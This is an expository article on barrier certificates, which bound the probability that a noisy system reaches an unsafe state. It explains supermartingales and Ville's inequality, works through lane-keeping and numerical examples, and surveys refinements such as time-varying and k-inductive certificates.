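# Barrier certificates for stochastic systems and for systems with learned components

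## The safety question for a system with random behaviour

A barrier certificate is a mathematical function used to prove an upper limit on the probability that a system reaches an unsafe state. Engineers use these certificates for machines subject to random disturbances, such as a drone in turbulence or a car in gusty wind. The method comes from control theory, the study of how to steer physical systems, and is a type of formal verification, which aims to prove that a system meets its requirements rather than to test it. The function assigns a number to every state, low where the system starts and high where it is unsafe. If that number does not rise much on average from one moment to the next, the system is unlikely to reach the unsafe states.

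### The parts of the problem

Picture a car on a straight road in gusts. Its *state* is whatever one must know now to predict what comes next. A realistic model would include heading and speed, but one number will do here: the distance x, in metres, between the car and the centre of its lane. Time runs in steps. At each step the steering removes part of the offset and a gust adds a random shove:

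x(t+1) = a·x(t) + w(t)

The shove w(t) is the *noise*, and a is the share of the offset that remains after steering. The whole rule is the *transition*. Because of the noise, the present state can lead to a range of next states, some more probable than others. A *stochastic system* is any system whose next state depends on its present state and on random noise. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) allows the transition to be almost any function, including a neural network, as long as the noise at each step is independent of earlier noise and follows the same distribution.

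The *initial set* contains the states in which the system may start, for example those within 25 centimetres of the centre. The *unsafe set* contains the states it must never enter, in this example every offset beyond one metre. The *safe set* contains all other states. The *horizon* T is the number of steps the safety claim covers.

The safety question is how likely the car is to enter the unsafe set at any step up to T, starting from the worst state in the initial set. A car that leaves its lane at step 4 and returns by step 10 has still failed.

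One can also ask for the probability that the car *ever* leaves the lane, but for many systems the answer is useless. If the gusts follow a bell curve, a gust of any size can occur, so from every offset inside the lane the car has at least some small chance p of being blown out at the next step. Its chance of surviving n steps is then at most (1−p)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. Laurenti and Lahijanian point out that, in general, a system can have a nonzero probability of staying safe forever only if the safe set contains a region that the system never leaves. The car would have such a region if the gusts had a hard limit and the steering were firm, but with bell-curve gusts a claim of safety needs a finite horizon T.

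### Expectation and supermartingales

A gambler holds £10 and bets £1 on red at a roulette wheel with 37 pockets, 18 of them red. After the bet, the gambler has £11 with probability 18/37 and £9 with probability 19/37. The *expectation* is the average of these outcomes weighted by their probabilities, about £9.97. Later, the gambler has £14 and bets £1 on red again. Given what has happened so far, the expected holding after this bet is about £13.97. This is a *conditional expectation*, an average over what is still uncertain, with the past held fixed.

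The gambler's money is a *supermartingale*, a random sequence whose expected next value, given the past, is no larger than its present value. Despite the prefix, a supermartingale falls or stays level on average. The gambler can still win on a given evening, but large gains are rare. A gambler who starts with £10 and cannot borrow has at most one chance in ten of ever holding £100, however long the evening lasts. A barrier certificate B applies the same reasoning to the car. The sequence B(x(0)), B(x(1)), B(x(2)), … corresponds to the gambler's money, and reaching the unsafe set corresponds to reaching £100.

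### Simulation, grids and certificates

The obvious way to estimate the car's risk is to simulate it many times and count the failures. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews methods of this kind, which require running the system but no knowledge of its internals. The number of runs needed does not grow with the number of state variables, which is a great advantage for complex machines, but it does grow as failures become rarer. If N independent runs produce no failure, the failure probability is below roughly 3/N with 95 percent confidence, so showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure.

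Showing that a system is safe by driving it on real roads takes an impractical number of miles. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, used New York's taxis as a benchmark. The 13,437 taxis drove 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes with death or serious injury in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 122.8 million miles without such a crash to show, with 60 percent confidence, that it is at least as safe. By the same formula, 95 percent confidence requires about 400 million miles. Koopman and Wagner call their figures optimistic because the calculation assumes representative testing and independent crashes.

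Simulation also cannot cover every case, however many runs are made. Each run tests one starting offset and one sequence of gusts, and there are infinitely many possible offsets and sequences. For this reason, Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, warned that simulation alone may miss bad behaviour.

An analyst can bound the risk from every starting state by cutting the safe set into a grid of cells and working backwards from the horizon. At step T the probability of having failed is 1 in the unsafe set and 0 in every other cell. One step earlier, a cell's value is the average of the values of the cells the system may jump to, weighted by the jump probabilities. The analyst calculates this average for the worst point in the cell, so that the result does not understate the risk. After T rounds, each cell's value is a guaranteed upper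 limit on the probability of failure from that cell. Laurenti and Lahijanian tried this on a system that matches the car with no steering correction (a = 1), gusts with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and a horizon of ten steps. The true probability of staying in the lane is 0.9884. A grid of 20 cells gave a guarantee of only 0.751, and a grid of 100 cells gave 0.975. They also proved that the guarantee converges to the true probability as the cells shrink. However, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, and at a hundred cells per variable, a system with six variables needs a trillion.

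A certificate requires neither runs nor cells. The analyst searches for a function B that satisfies a few inequalities at every state. These inequalities imply the bound for all initial states at once, so the analyst does not have to follow the system through time. Finding B means solving a single optimisation problem, which is often hard. The resulting bound is as rigorous as the grid's but usually weaker. On the same lane, the best polynomial certificate that Laurenti and Lahijanian computed guaranteed a probability of at least 0.8386 that the car stays in its lane. The car leaves its lane about 1.2 percent of the time, but the certificate proves only that it does so less than about 16 percent of the time. If the search fails, the analyst learns nothing about the system, which may still be safe.

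Grids and certificates share one weakness with computer simulation, because all three apply only to the model. If real gusts are stronger than the modelled ones, the proof does not apply to the real road.

### The deterministic certificate

The certificate began as a tool for systems without probabilities. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, worked on hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches, as when a thermostat turns on a heater. They borrowed the term "barrier certificate" from earlier work on checking models against data. In the simplest case the state x moves continuously at a rate f(x, d), where d is a disturbance, unknown but confined to a known range. The analyst looks for a differentiable function B such that

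- B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state,
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state,
- (∂B/∂x)·f(x, d) ≤ 0 at every state x and for every allowed disturbance d.

The expression in the last line is the rate at which B changes as the system moves. Along any trajectory, B starts at or below zero and never increases, so it can never become positive. Every unsafe state has a positive B, so no trajectory reaches one. This proof doesn't require computing the trajectories. The states where B = 0 form the barrier that gives the method its name.

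If the air is still and a car's steering pulls it back towards the centre at a rate equal to its offset, then f(x) = −x, and B(x) = x² − 0.5 is a barrier certificate. B is negative within 25 centimetres of the centre and positive beyond one metre, and its rate of change as the car moves is −2x², which is never positive.

Suppose a crosswind can now push the car sideways at up to 0.1 metres per second. Five centimetres from the centre, the wind can push outwards harder than the steering pulls back, so B can rise and the last condition fails. The car is still safe, because at an offset of 0.71 metres, where B = 0, the steering is much stronger than the wind. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a review of the field, calls this the major limitation of conditions of this type, which forbid the system to cross any level of B outwards, even harmless ones near the middle.

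Imposing the last condition only on the barrier itself, where B = 0, does not guarantee safety. Checking motion only on a boundary goes back to Nagumo's theorem of 1942, which gives a test for whether a system can leave a set. The main theorem of Prajna and Jadbabaie imposed the condition only on the barrier, and as printed it is wrong. Prajna's thesis of the following year contains a counterexample. Let a point move to the right at constant speed, starting at −1 or further left, with everything from 1 onwards unsafe, and let B(x) = x³. At x = 0, the only place where B = 0, the rate of change of B is zero, so the condition holds, yet the point still reaches the unsafe set. The thesis repairs the theorem by requiring B to decrease strictly on the barrier, which the car in the crosswind satisfies. The stricter conditions listed above are sound without this repair. Under them, any weighted average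 of two valid certificates is also valid, so a computer can search for one by convex optimisation. By 2005 the deterministic method had worked on a model of a NASA life support system with six modes of operation and ten continuous variables.

### The step to stochastic systems

The deterministic conditions require the disturbance to stay within a known range, but normally distributed gusts can be arbitrarily large. There is always some sequence of gusts that would blow the car off the road, so a worst-case analysis classifies almost every noisy system as unsafe, however unlikely an accident is. *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (December 2004) replaced the question of whether the system can reach the unsafe set with that of how likely it is to do so.

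Under the new conditions in Prajna's thesis, B must be nonnegative everywhere and at least 1 on the unsafe set, and its largest value on the initial set, η, should be small. B no longer has to fall along every trajectory, but its value must form a supermartingale. An inequality for nonnegative supermartingales then guarantees that the probability of ever reaching the unsafe set is at most η. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007) brought the deterministic and stochastic methods together in one journal article. Recent work such as *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) still takes its basic safety theorem from that article.

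*Safety verification of discrete-time stochastic systems* (Mathiesen, 2026) dates the probability theory to the 1960s and attributes the long delay in applying it to the difficulty of finding suitable functions for complex systems. The 2004 and 2007 papers gave a way to compute such functions, at least for systems described by polynomials.

The supermartingale condition is too strict for the car in bell-curve gusts. The car is certain to leave its lane sooner or later, so no certificate can truthfully put the probability of "ever" below 1. Later authors therefore let B rise a little and claimed less in return. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) recounts how this happened for continuous time. For systems that move in steps, *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) gives the relaxed requirement,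 known here as the *drift condition*:

E[B(x(t+1)) | x(t)] ≤ B(x(t)) + c

The left side is the conditional expectation of the next value of B, and c is the largest rise allowed per step. The probability of reaching the unsafe set within T steps is then at most η + cT.

### Chance in the system and luck in the sample

Two different probabilities appear in this subject, and they are easy to confuse because both are often given as percentages in the same sentence. The first describes the system's random behaviour. In the lane example, gusts make the car leave the lane within ten steps with probability 0.0116 from the worst starting offset, and this probability is the same whether or not anyone observes the car. The second measures how far the analyst can trust a conclusion drawn from the particular samples collected.

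Suppose an analyst who does not know the figure of 0.0116 simulates the car 200 times from that offset. With a probability of about 0.097, all 200 runs stay in the lane. The standard calculation then lets the analyst state, with 90 percent confidence, that the car's failure probability is below 1.15 percent. The statement is false, because the true probability is 1.16 percent. The calculation is still correct, since 90 percent confidence allows for a misleading sample up to one time in ten. Likewise, the 60 percent in Koopman and Wagner's example measures the strength of the evidence from a crash-free record of 122.8 million miles, not a property of any car.

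The confidence is usually written as 1−β, where β bounds the chance that the drawn samples were misleading. A certificate computed from a fully known model uses no samples, so it has no β and its bound concerns only the noise. When the model is unknown and the certificate is built from recorded data, the result includes both a confidence and a probability bound, for instance "with confidence 99.9 percent over the data, the probability of leaving the lane within ten steps is at most 5 percent". Collecting more data can raise the confidence and may allow a tighter probability bound, but it does not change the strength of the gusts.

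## How a barrier certificate bounds the probability of harm

The short proof of the bound η + cT follows the reasoning about the gambler at the roulette wheel, with one correction because B may rise a little at each step.

### The four conditions

For a system that moves in steps, B is a barrier certificate if there are two numbers η ≥ 0 and c ≥ 0 such that

- B(x) ≥ 0 at every state x,
- B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state x,
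- B(x) ≤ η at every initial state x,
- E[B(x(t+1)) | x(t) = x] ≤ B(x) + c at every safe state x.

*Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) starts from this form of the conditions. If all four hold, the probability that the system enters the unsafe set by step T is at most η + cT for any initial state.

The number 1 in the second condition only fixes the scale. If a function is at least 50 on the unsafe set, dividing it by 50 makes it at least 1 there and shrinks η and c by the same factor. The bound therefore depends on how large B is on the unsafe set relative to its starting value and its average rise per step.

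The last condition on the list, the drift condition, concerns a single step. *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability* (Kushner, 1974) stresses the advantage of deriving a statement about whole paths from a local calculation.

Papers differ in where they impose the drift condition. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* imposes it at every state, including the unsafe ones. Steinhardt and Tedrake, in *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, impose it only inside the region that the system should not leave. The weaker requirement is enough because nothing that happens after the system first enters the unsafe set can change whether it entered. This requirement also helps with machines that are stable only near their working point. A motor that holds a pendulum upright can correct small tilts, but past some angle the pendulum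 falls whatever the motor does, so a polynomial B that grows with the angle rises by far more than any useful c.

If B need not be a polynomial, the two requirements are equally strong, because capping at 1 turns a B that satisfies the drift condition only on the safe set into one that satisfies it everywhere. Where the capped function equals 1, its expected next value cannot be higher. Everywhere else the state is safe, and capping can only lower the expected next value. However, the capped function is generally not a polynomial, and most software for finding certificates works with polynomials. Some early versions also assumed that the system never leaves some larger known set. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) lists several later papers that relax this assumption.

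### Ville's inequality

The proof rests on a result about supermartingales that never fall below zero. If W(0), W(1), W(2), … is such a sequence and λ is any positive number, then

P(W(t) ≥ λ at some time t) ≤ W(0)/λ.

This is Ville's inequality, and it gives the one-in-ten limit for the gambler who starts with £10 and cannot borrow. Suppose the gambler stops playing on reaching £100, and let p be the probability of getting there before midnight. Each round brings either a bet with an expected loss or no bet at all, so the expected holding at midnight is at most £10. But the gambler holds at least £100 at midnight with probability p, and never holds less than nothing, so the expected holding is also at least p × £100. Hence p is at most 1/10. The argument works for any closing time, so the limit also applies to a casino that never closes. Replacing £10 with W(0) and £100 with λ gives the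 general proof.

The ban on borrowing is essential. A gambler with unlimited credit could always stake the amount still missing, first £90, then £180 after a loss, then £360. Each bet loses money on average, but red eventually comes up and the gambler then holds £100. The first condition, B ≥ 0, plays the same role as the ban on borrowing.

The requirement that B be nonnegative can be restrictive in robotics. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) uses a function h that is positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones, as is common in work on control barrier functions. If h never exceeds some number M, then B = 1 − h/M is nonnegative and Ville's inequality applies. For the paper's walking robot, however, the natural choice of h is the distance to an obstacle, which has no upper limit. The paper therefore uses Freedman's inequality, which allows negative values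 but requires limits on the size and variance of the jumps.

Ville's inequality cannot be improved without further information. If the gambler stakes the whole £10 on a fair bet that pays £100 with probability 1/10, the probability of reaching £100 is exactly 1/10, which equals the bound. Kushner makes the same point about his own bound and concludes that a good function must fit the particular system.

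### The proof of the bound

For a fixed initial state x(0), let τ be the first step at which the system is in the unsafe set. Let y(t) be a second process that equals x(t) up to step τ and stays at x(τ) afterward. The process y(t) enters the unsafe set by step T if and only if x(t) does, so a bound on the probability for y(t) also holds for x(t). Because y(t) stops at τ, we don't need to know how the system behaves after a failure. By the drift condition, B(y(t)) rises by at most c per step on average from a safe state, and it doesn't change from an unsafe state.

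B(y(t)) is not yet a supermartingale, because it may rise. To correct for this, add an allowance of c for every step that remains:

W(t) = B(y(t)) + c(T − t), for t = 0, 1, …, T.

In each step the first term rises by at most c on average, while the allowance falls by exactly c. In symbols, if y(t) is safe, then

E[W(t+1) | past] ≤ B(y(t)) + c + c(T − t − 1) = W(t).

If y(t) is unsafe, W falls by c. Either way W does not rise on average, and it is never negative because neither B nor the allowance is. It is a nonnegative supermartingale, so Ville's inequality with λ = 1 gives

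P(W(t) ≥ 1 at some t ≤ T) ≤ W(0) = B(x(0)) + cT ≤ η + cT.

If the system enters the unsafe set at a step τ ≤ T, then B(y(τ)) ≥ 1 and so W(τ) ≥ 1. The probability of failure is therefore at most that of the event on the left, which proves the bound. Cosner and colleagues use the same allowance in their proof of the finite-horizon result.

Steinhardt and Tedrake derive the bound from Markov's inequality, without citing Ville's inequality. The frozen process stays where it failed, so it is enough to check it at step T. The average of B(y(T)) is at most η + cT, and B(y(T)) is at least 1 after any failure. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with average m is at least 1 with probability at most m, so the probability of failure is at most η + cT. The two proofs are closely related, because Ville's inequality is itself Markov's inequality applied to a sequence that stops on reaching λ.

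A third proof works backwards in time, as the grid method does. Let V(k, x) be the probability that the system, starting from x, enters the unsafe set within k steps. V(0, x) is 1 at unsafe states and 0 at safe ones, so it is at most B(x) everywhere. Suppose that V(k−1, x) ≤ B(x) + (k−1)c at every x. From a safe state, V(k, x) is the average of V(k−1, ·) over the next state, which is at most the average of B plus (k−1)c, and by the drift condition at most B(x) + kc. At an unsafe state, V is 1 and B is at least 1, so the inequality holds there too. Mazouz and colleagues use this argument to prove a more general statement that allows B to change from step to step. A grid approximates each of the functions V(1, ·), V(2, ·), …, V(T, ·) cell by cell, while a certificate uses a single function B to bound them all, with an added term that grows by c per step.

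### A worked example

Consider the system

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t),

where w(t) follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. It is the car from the first section with steering that removes a tenth of the offset per step, on a wider road. The system starts somewhere with |x| ≤ 0.5, every state with |x| ≥ 2 is unsafe, and the horizon is T = 20.

The simplest candidate is B(x) = x²/4. It is never negative, and it equals 1 at |x| = 2 and is larger beyond. Its largest value on the initial set is η = 0.25/4 = 0.0625. For the drift condition, square the next state and take the average. The cross term vanishes because w averages to zero, and the average of w² is 0.01, so

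E[B(x(t+1)) | x(t) = x] = (0.81x² + 0.01)/4 = B(x) − 0.0475x² + 0.0025.

The expected change in B is largest at x = 0, where it is 0.0025, so the smallest valid c is 0.0025. The probability of failure within 20 steps is at most 0.0625 + 20 × 0.0025 = 0.1125.

A fourth power does much better. With B(x) = x⁴/16, η falls to 0.0625/16, or about 0.0039. The average of (0.9x + w)⁴ is 0.6561x⁴ + 0.0486x² + 0.0003, using the fact that the average of w⁴ is 3 × 0.1⁴. The expected change in B is then

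(−0.3439x⁴ + 0.0486x² + 0.0003)/16,

which is largest at |x| ≈ 0.27, where it is about 0.000126. Twenty such steps add 0.0025, and the bound is about 0.0064.

Kushner observes that faster-growing functions usually give better bounds. A higher power lowers B near the start relative to its value at the edge. Here η is (0.5/2)ˢ for the power s, so raising the power by two divides η by 16. But a steeper function also gives more weight to rare large gusts, and at some point c stops falling fast enough to justify raising the power further.

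Exponential functions grow faster than any power. Steinhardt and Tedrake use functions of the form e^(ax²) − 1, or the equivalent for several variables. They keep the exponent quadratic because a cubic or higher term would make the expected value infinite under bell-curve noise. For this example, a = 8.5 works well. The average of e^(8.5x²) after one step is about 1.098·e^(8.295x²), which exceeds the current value, e^(8.5x²), by at most 0.43. Dividing the function by e³⁴ − 1 makes B equal 1 at |x| = 2 and gives the last row of the table.

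| B(x) | η | 20c | Bound on failure within 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| x²/4 | 0.0625 | 0.05 | 0.1125 |
| x⁴/16 | 0.0039 | 0.0025 | 0.0064 |
| x⁶/64 | 0.00024 | 0.00037 | 0.00062 |
| (e^(8.5x²) − 1)/(e³⁴ − 1) | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

This system is simple enough to check directly. The state at step t follows a bell curve with mean 0.9ᵗx(0) and a standard deviation that never exceeds 0.23. Even from the worst start, |x(0)| = 0.5, the nearer edge of the safe set is always more than 8.4 standard deviations from the mean. The probabilities of being outside the safe set at each of the 20 steps add up to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the probability of failure cannot exceed this sum. All four rows of the table are therefore correct, but the first overstates the probability of failure by a factor of several hundred trillion. An analyst who tried only x²/4 would have proved that the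 system fails at most about one time in nine, and could not have told from the certificate how much safer it really is.

The bound also grows with the horizon. It reaches 1, and is useless from then on, after 375 steps with x²/4 and after about 7,900 steps with x⁴/16. Steinhardt and Tedrake showed that a steep enough B can cover much longer periods. They modelled a pendulum kept upright by a controller, with noise every hundredth of a second, and asked how likely it was to tilt by more than 30 degrees within an hour, or 360,000 steps. For a fairly large set of starting positions and speeds around upright, their certificate put the probability below one in a thousand. A separate estimate, from a simplified linear model, was as low as one in ten billion for the best starting states. They considered the certificate good enough in practice, because robot designers mostly want to know from which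 states a machine succeeds, say, 99 percent of the time.

### Safety without a time limit

If c = 0, the bound η + cT equals η for every T. As T grows, the probability of failing by step T approaches the probability of ever entering the unsafe set, so the latter is also at most η. This result is the discrete-time counterpart of the original stochastic certificate of 2004. *Formal Synthesis of Stochastic Systems via Control Barrier Certificates*, which uses the method to design controllers, notes it as a special case.

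For the worked example, c = 0 gives no useful bound. From x = 0, the safest state, a single gust carries the system to |x| ≥ 2 if it is at least 20 standard deviations in size, which has a probability of about 5.5 × 10⁻⁸⁹. The probability of leaving at the next step is higher from every other safe state, so the system, like the car in bell-curve gusts, eventually fails with probability 1 from every starting state. If some B satisfies the four conditions with c = 0, then the probability of eventual failure from x(0) is at most B(x(0)). B must therefore be at least 1 at every starting state, and so η ≥ 1. The constant function B = 1 satisfies the conditions, but it proves only that the probability of failure is at most 1.

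Starting from x = 0 and taking ten steps a second, the system would need more than 500 million years to reach an even chance of failure. An engineer could therefore reasonably disregard the fact that it is certain to fail eventually, which is the practical reason for choosing a finite horizon. Cosner and colleagues give a harsher example, in which the noise has standard deviation 1 and the system must stay within 1 of the centre. Even the best possible controller fails at each step with a probability of at least 30 percent.

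The formula for x²/4 also shows the obstacle. The function is lowest at x = 0, so a gust in either direction raises it. Steinhardt and Tedrake state the general rule that a smooth system with Gaussian noise has no suitable supermartingale unless the noise fades away at the point where the system settles.

Where the noise does fade, c = 0 can work well. Kushner discusses a controller that measures its output at irregular moments, so each step multiplies the state by a random factor. Suppose the factor is 0.5 or 1.2 with equal probability, and keep the same initial and unsafe sets. For B(x) = (|x|/2)ˢ, the drift condition with c = 0 requires the average of the factor's s-th power to be at most 1. For s = 2, this average is 0.845 and the probability of ever failing is at most 1/16. For s = 3, it is 0.927 and the bound drops to 1/64. For s = 4, it is 1.068 and the condition fails. In *Stochastic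 Stability and the Design of Feedback Controls*, a report from the 1960s, Kushner proposes the general procedure of raising a working function to the highest power for which it still does not increase on average.

A hard limit on the noise can have the same effect. Suppose that gusts in the worked example never exceed 0.1 in size. From any state with |x| ≤ 1, the next state satisfies |x| ≤ 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, so the system never leaves this interval. Let B(x) be 0 inside the interval and |x| − 1 outside it. The four conditions then hold with c = 0 and η = 0, and the probability of failure is zero at every horizon. The bell-curve example differs only in that some gusts exceed 0.1, which rules out every useful certificate with c = 0.

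### Continuous time

Many physical systems move continuously, and engineers often model them with a stochastic differential equation,

dx = f(x)dt + g(x)dW.

Here f is the rate at which the state would move without noise, g sets the strength of the noise, and W is Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk with very many tiny steps. There is no next step over which to average B. Instead, the *generator* gives the expected rate of change of B at a state:

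LB(x) = the limit, as h shrinks to zero, of (E[B(x(t+h)) | x(t) = x] − B(x))/h.

For a single state variable and a B with two continuous derivatives, this becomes

LB(x) = f(x)B′(x) + ½g(x)²B″(x).

The first term is the rate of change in the deterministic certificate. The second comes from the noise and is positive wherever B curves upwards. There, a push outwards raises B by more than an equal push inwards lowers it, so noise that is symmetric in x still raises B on average.

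The first three conditions stay as they are, and the fourth becomes LB(x) ≤ c at every safe state, where c is now a rate per unit of time. The probability of entering the unsafe set at any moment up to T is again at most η + cT. The proof again stops the process, this time at τ, the moment of failure or the horizon, whichever comes first. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics*, describe the tool that replaces the sum over steps. This tool, Dynkin's formula, plays the role that the fundamental theorem of calculus plays for ordinary functions:

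E[B(x(τ))] = B(x(0)) + E[∫ LB(x(s)) ds], with the integral running from 0 to τ.

Because LB is at most c and τ is at most T, the right side is at most η + cT. If the system has failed, B(x(τ)) is at least 1, so by Markov's inequality the probability of failure by time T is at most η + cT. When c = 0, this bound doesn't depend on T, so the probability of ever failing is at most η.

The worked example has a close continuous relative, dx = −0.1x dt + 0.1 dW. Approximating this equation with steps of length 1 gives back x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t). For B(x) = x²/4, the generator is

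LB(x) = −0.1x · x/2 + ½ · 0.01 · ½ = −0.05x² + 0.0025,

so c is 0.0025 and the bound for T = 20 is 0.1125, as before. The two guarantees nevertheless cover different things. The discrete one says nothing about the time between steps, when the real system might leave the safe set and return unnoticed. The continuous one covers every moment, but where it concerns a controlled machine it generally presupposes a controller that reacts without delay. Cosner and colleagues regard this as a strong assumption for real machines, whose sensors and motors work in discrete steps, and they choose discrete time for that reason.

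### Who proved what

Papers on barrier certificates credit the bound to different people. The French mathematician Jean Ville first published the inequality for nonnegative supermartingales in 1939. The first stochastic certificates used a result that Feng and colleagues call Doob's martingale inequality, after the American mathematician Joseph Doob. Kushner cites Doob's 1953 textbook, *Stochastic Processes*, for supermartingales.

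Harold Kushner, a control theorist at Brown University, applied this theory to the question of how long a noisy system stays near its target. Recent papers usually cite his 1967 book, *Stochastic Stability and Control*. *Formal Synthesis of Stochastic Systems via Control Barrier Certificates*, for example, traces the lemma behind η + cT to a theorem in that book. But Kushner had published finite-time bounds a year earlier, in *Finite time stochastic stability and the analysis of tracking systems* (1966). That paper bounds the probability that a function of the state exceeds a given level before time T, in both discrete and continuous time, and builds on theorems of the Russian mathematician Eugene Dynkin.

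Steinhardt and Tedrake, in work published at a conference in 2011 and in a journal in 2012, called functions that satisfy the relaxed drift condition *c-martingales*, a name still in use. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) cites them together with Kushner's book as the source of the method. By their own account, Kushner's 1966 bounds were very similar to theirs and his theory was more complete, since it included a sharper version in which the guaranteed probability of success decays exponentially with time, whereas theirs decays linearly. Kushner had no general way to find good functions, and Steinhardt and Tedrake supplied an algorithm for one family of them.

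The discrete-time c-martingale bound is the first theorem in Steinhardt and Tedrake's paper. It imposes the drift condition only inside the safe region and lets the allowance c differ from step to step. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* credits them with c-martingales for stochastic differential equations but dates the extension to discrete time to later work on temporal logic. That work used the existing bound to verify more complicated requirements, such as avoiding one region after having visited another.

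## Why the bound is often loose, and conditions that tighten it

In the worked example, the certificate x²/4 bounds the probability of failure within 20 steps by 0.1125, while the true value is around 10⁻¹⁶. Better conditions on B can narrow such a gap, and a better choice of B can narrow it more.

### Where the slack comes from

From the worst start, |x| = 0.5, the true average of B after 20 steps is about 0.014. The proof overestimates it as 0.1125 because it adds c = 0.0025 at every step. This constant has to cover the worst state, x = 0, so the proof adds it even at |x| = 0.5, where the steering makes B fall by about 0.009 per step on average. The bound therefore grows linearly with T, while the true average of B settles at about 0.013.

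Markov's inequality causes the much larger error, the gap between 0.014 and 10⁻¹⁶. The inequality must hold even in an all-or-nothing case, like the gambler who stakes the whole £10 on one bet, but in the actual system B stays small and practically never reaches 1.

The inequality is exact only if B always ends at 0 or 1. One such function is the exact probability of failing in the remaining steps, which is 1 once the system has failed and 0 if time runs out first. How loose the bound is therefore depends on the choice of B. In practice, an analyst searches only a *template*, a family of functions with adjustable coefficients, such as all polynomials of degree six. Even the best function in the template may be far from the exact probability.

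Requiring more of B than necessary also loosens the bound. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) shows that the usual conditions can be stricter than necessary at unsafe states. *A Framework for Safe Probabilistic Invariance Verification of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a noisy oscillator that starts near the centre of a disc of radius 1 and should never leave it. In simulation, the estimated probability of staying inside is 1. When the conditions were imposed on the whole plane, the best certificate of degree eight proved a lower bound of only 0.0000002. A degree-eight certificate proved 0.9465 when the drift condition was imposed only inside the disc, and the other conditions only on a slightly larger disc that the system cannot jump out of in one step from inside the original disc.

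### Contraction

The drift condition allows the same rise c at every state. A *contraction* condition also uses the fact that B tends to fall where it is large:

E[B(x(t+1)) | x(t) = x] ≤ aB(x) + c at every safe state x.

If a ≤ 1 − c, the probability of failure by step T is at most

1 − (1−η)(1−c)ᵀ.

The backward proof from the previous section still works, with 1 − (1−B)(1−c)ᵏ in place of B + kc. The guaranteed probability of safety now decays exponentially, as in Kushner's sharper bound of 1966, and never reaches zero. If a > 1 − c, the bound becomes aᵀη + c(1 + a + … + aᵀ⁻¹), which equals η + cT when a = 1. Values of a above 1 are also allowed, which helps with systems that drift outwards.

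For x²/4 in the worked example, a = 0.81 and c = 0.0025. The bound for 20 steps improves only from 0.1125 to 0.108, but at 375 steps, where the linear bound reaches 1, the new bound is 0.63. The improvement at 20 steps is small because c must still be at least the expected value of B after one step from x = 0. The condition also permits a process in which B stays at 0 and jumps straight to 1 with probability c at each step, and a strong pull towards the centre does not make that jump less likely. The best 20-step bound that follows from a, c and η alone is 0.097.

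### A different function for each step

A state close to the edge is dangerous with 20 steps to go and much less so with one step to go. A single function B cannot reflect this difference, but a *time-varying certificate* can, because it uses a separate function B₀, B₁, …, B_T for each step. Every function must be nonnegative and at least 1 on the unsafe set, B₀ must be at most η on the initial set, and the drift condition links each function to the next:

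E[B₍ₜ₊₁₎(x(t+1)) | x(t) = x] ≤ Bₜ(x) + cₜ.

The bound is η + c₀ + c₁ + … + c₍T₋₁₎, so a large possible rise at one step no longer determines the amount added for every other step. The contraction bound is a special case, with Bₜ = 1 − (1−B)(1−c)ᵀ⁻ᵗ and every cₜ equal to zero.

If each Bₜ is the exact probability of failing between step t and the horizon, every cₜ is zero and the bound is exact. Mazouz and colleagues designed their time-varying certificates to approximate these exact functions, and got tighter bounds than with a single B. Their certificates also allow the unsafe set to change from step to step, as it does when an obstacle moves. However, an analyst has to find a separate function for each step. Steinhardt and Tedrake's pendulum example covers an hour in steps of a hundredth of a second, so it would need 360,000 functions.

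### Certificates that may rise for a few steps

Medical devices and power grids run for years, so a bound that grows with T is of little use for them. With c = 0 the bound has no time limit, but B may then never rise on average, not even for one step. Anand, Murali and colleagues (2022), in *k-Inductive Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, relax this requirement. Their *k-inductive certificate* may rise by up to c on average in any single step, provided that k steps together bring no rise:

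- E[B(x(t+1)) | x(t) = x] ≤ B(x) + c,
- E[B(x(t+k)) | x(t) = x] ≤ B(x).

The probability of ever failing is then at most kη + k(k−1)c/2. For example, when k = 3, the values of B at steps 0, 3, 6, … form a nonnegative supermartingale, as do those at steps 1, 4, 7, … and at steps 2, 5, 8, …. The three sequences start with expected values of at most η, η + c and η + 2c. By Ville's inequality, these also bound each sequence's probability of ever reaching 1, so the probability that any of them does is at most the sum, 3η + 3c.

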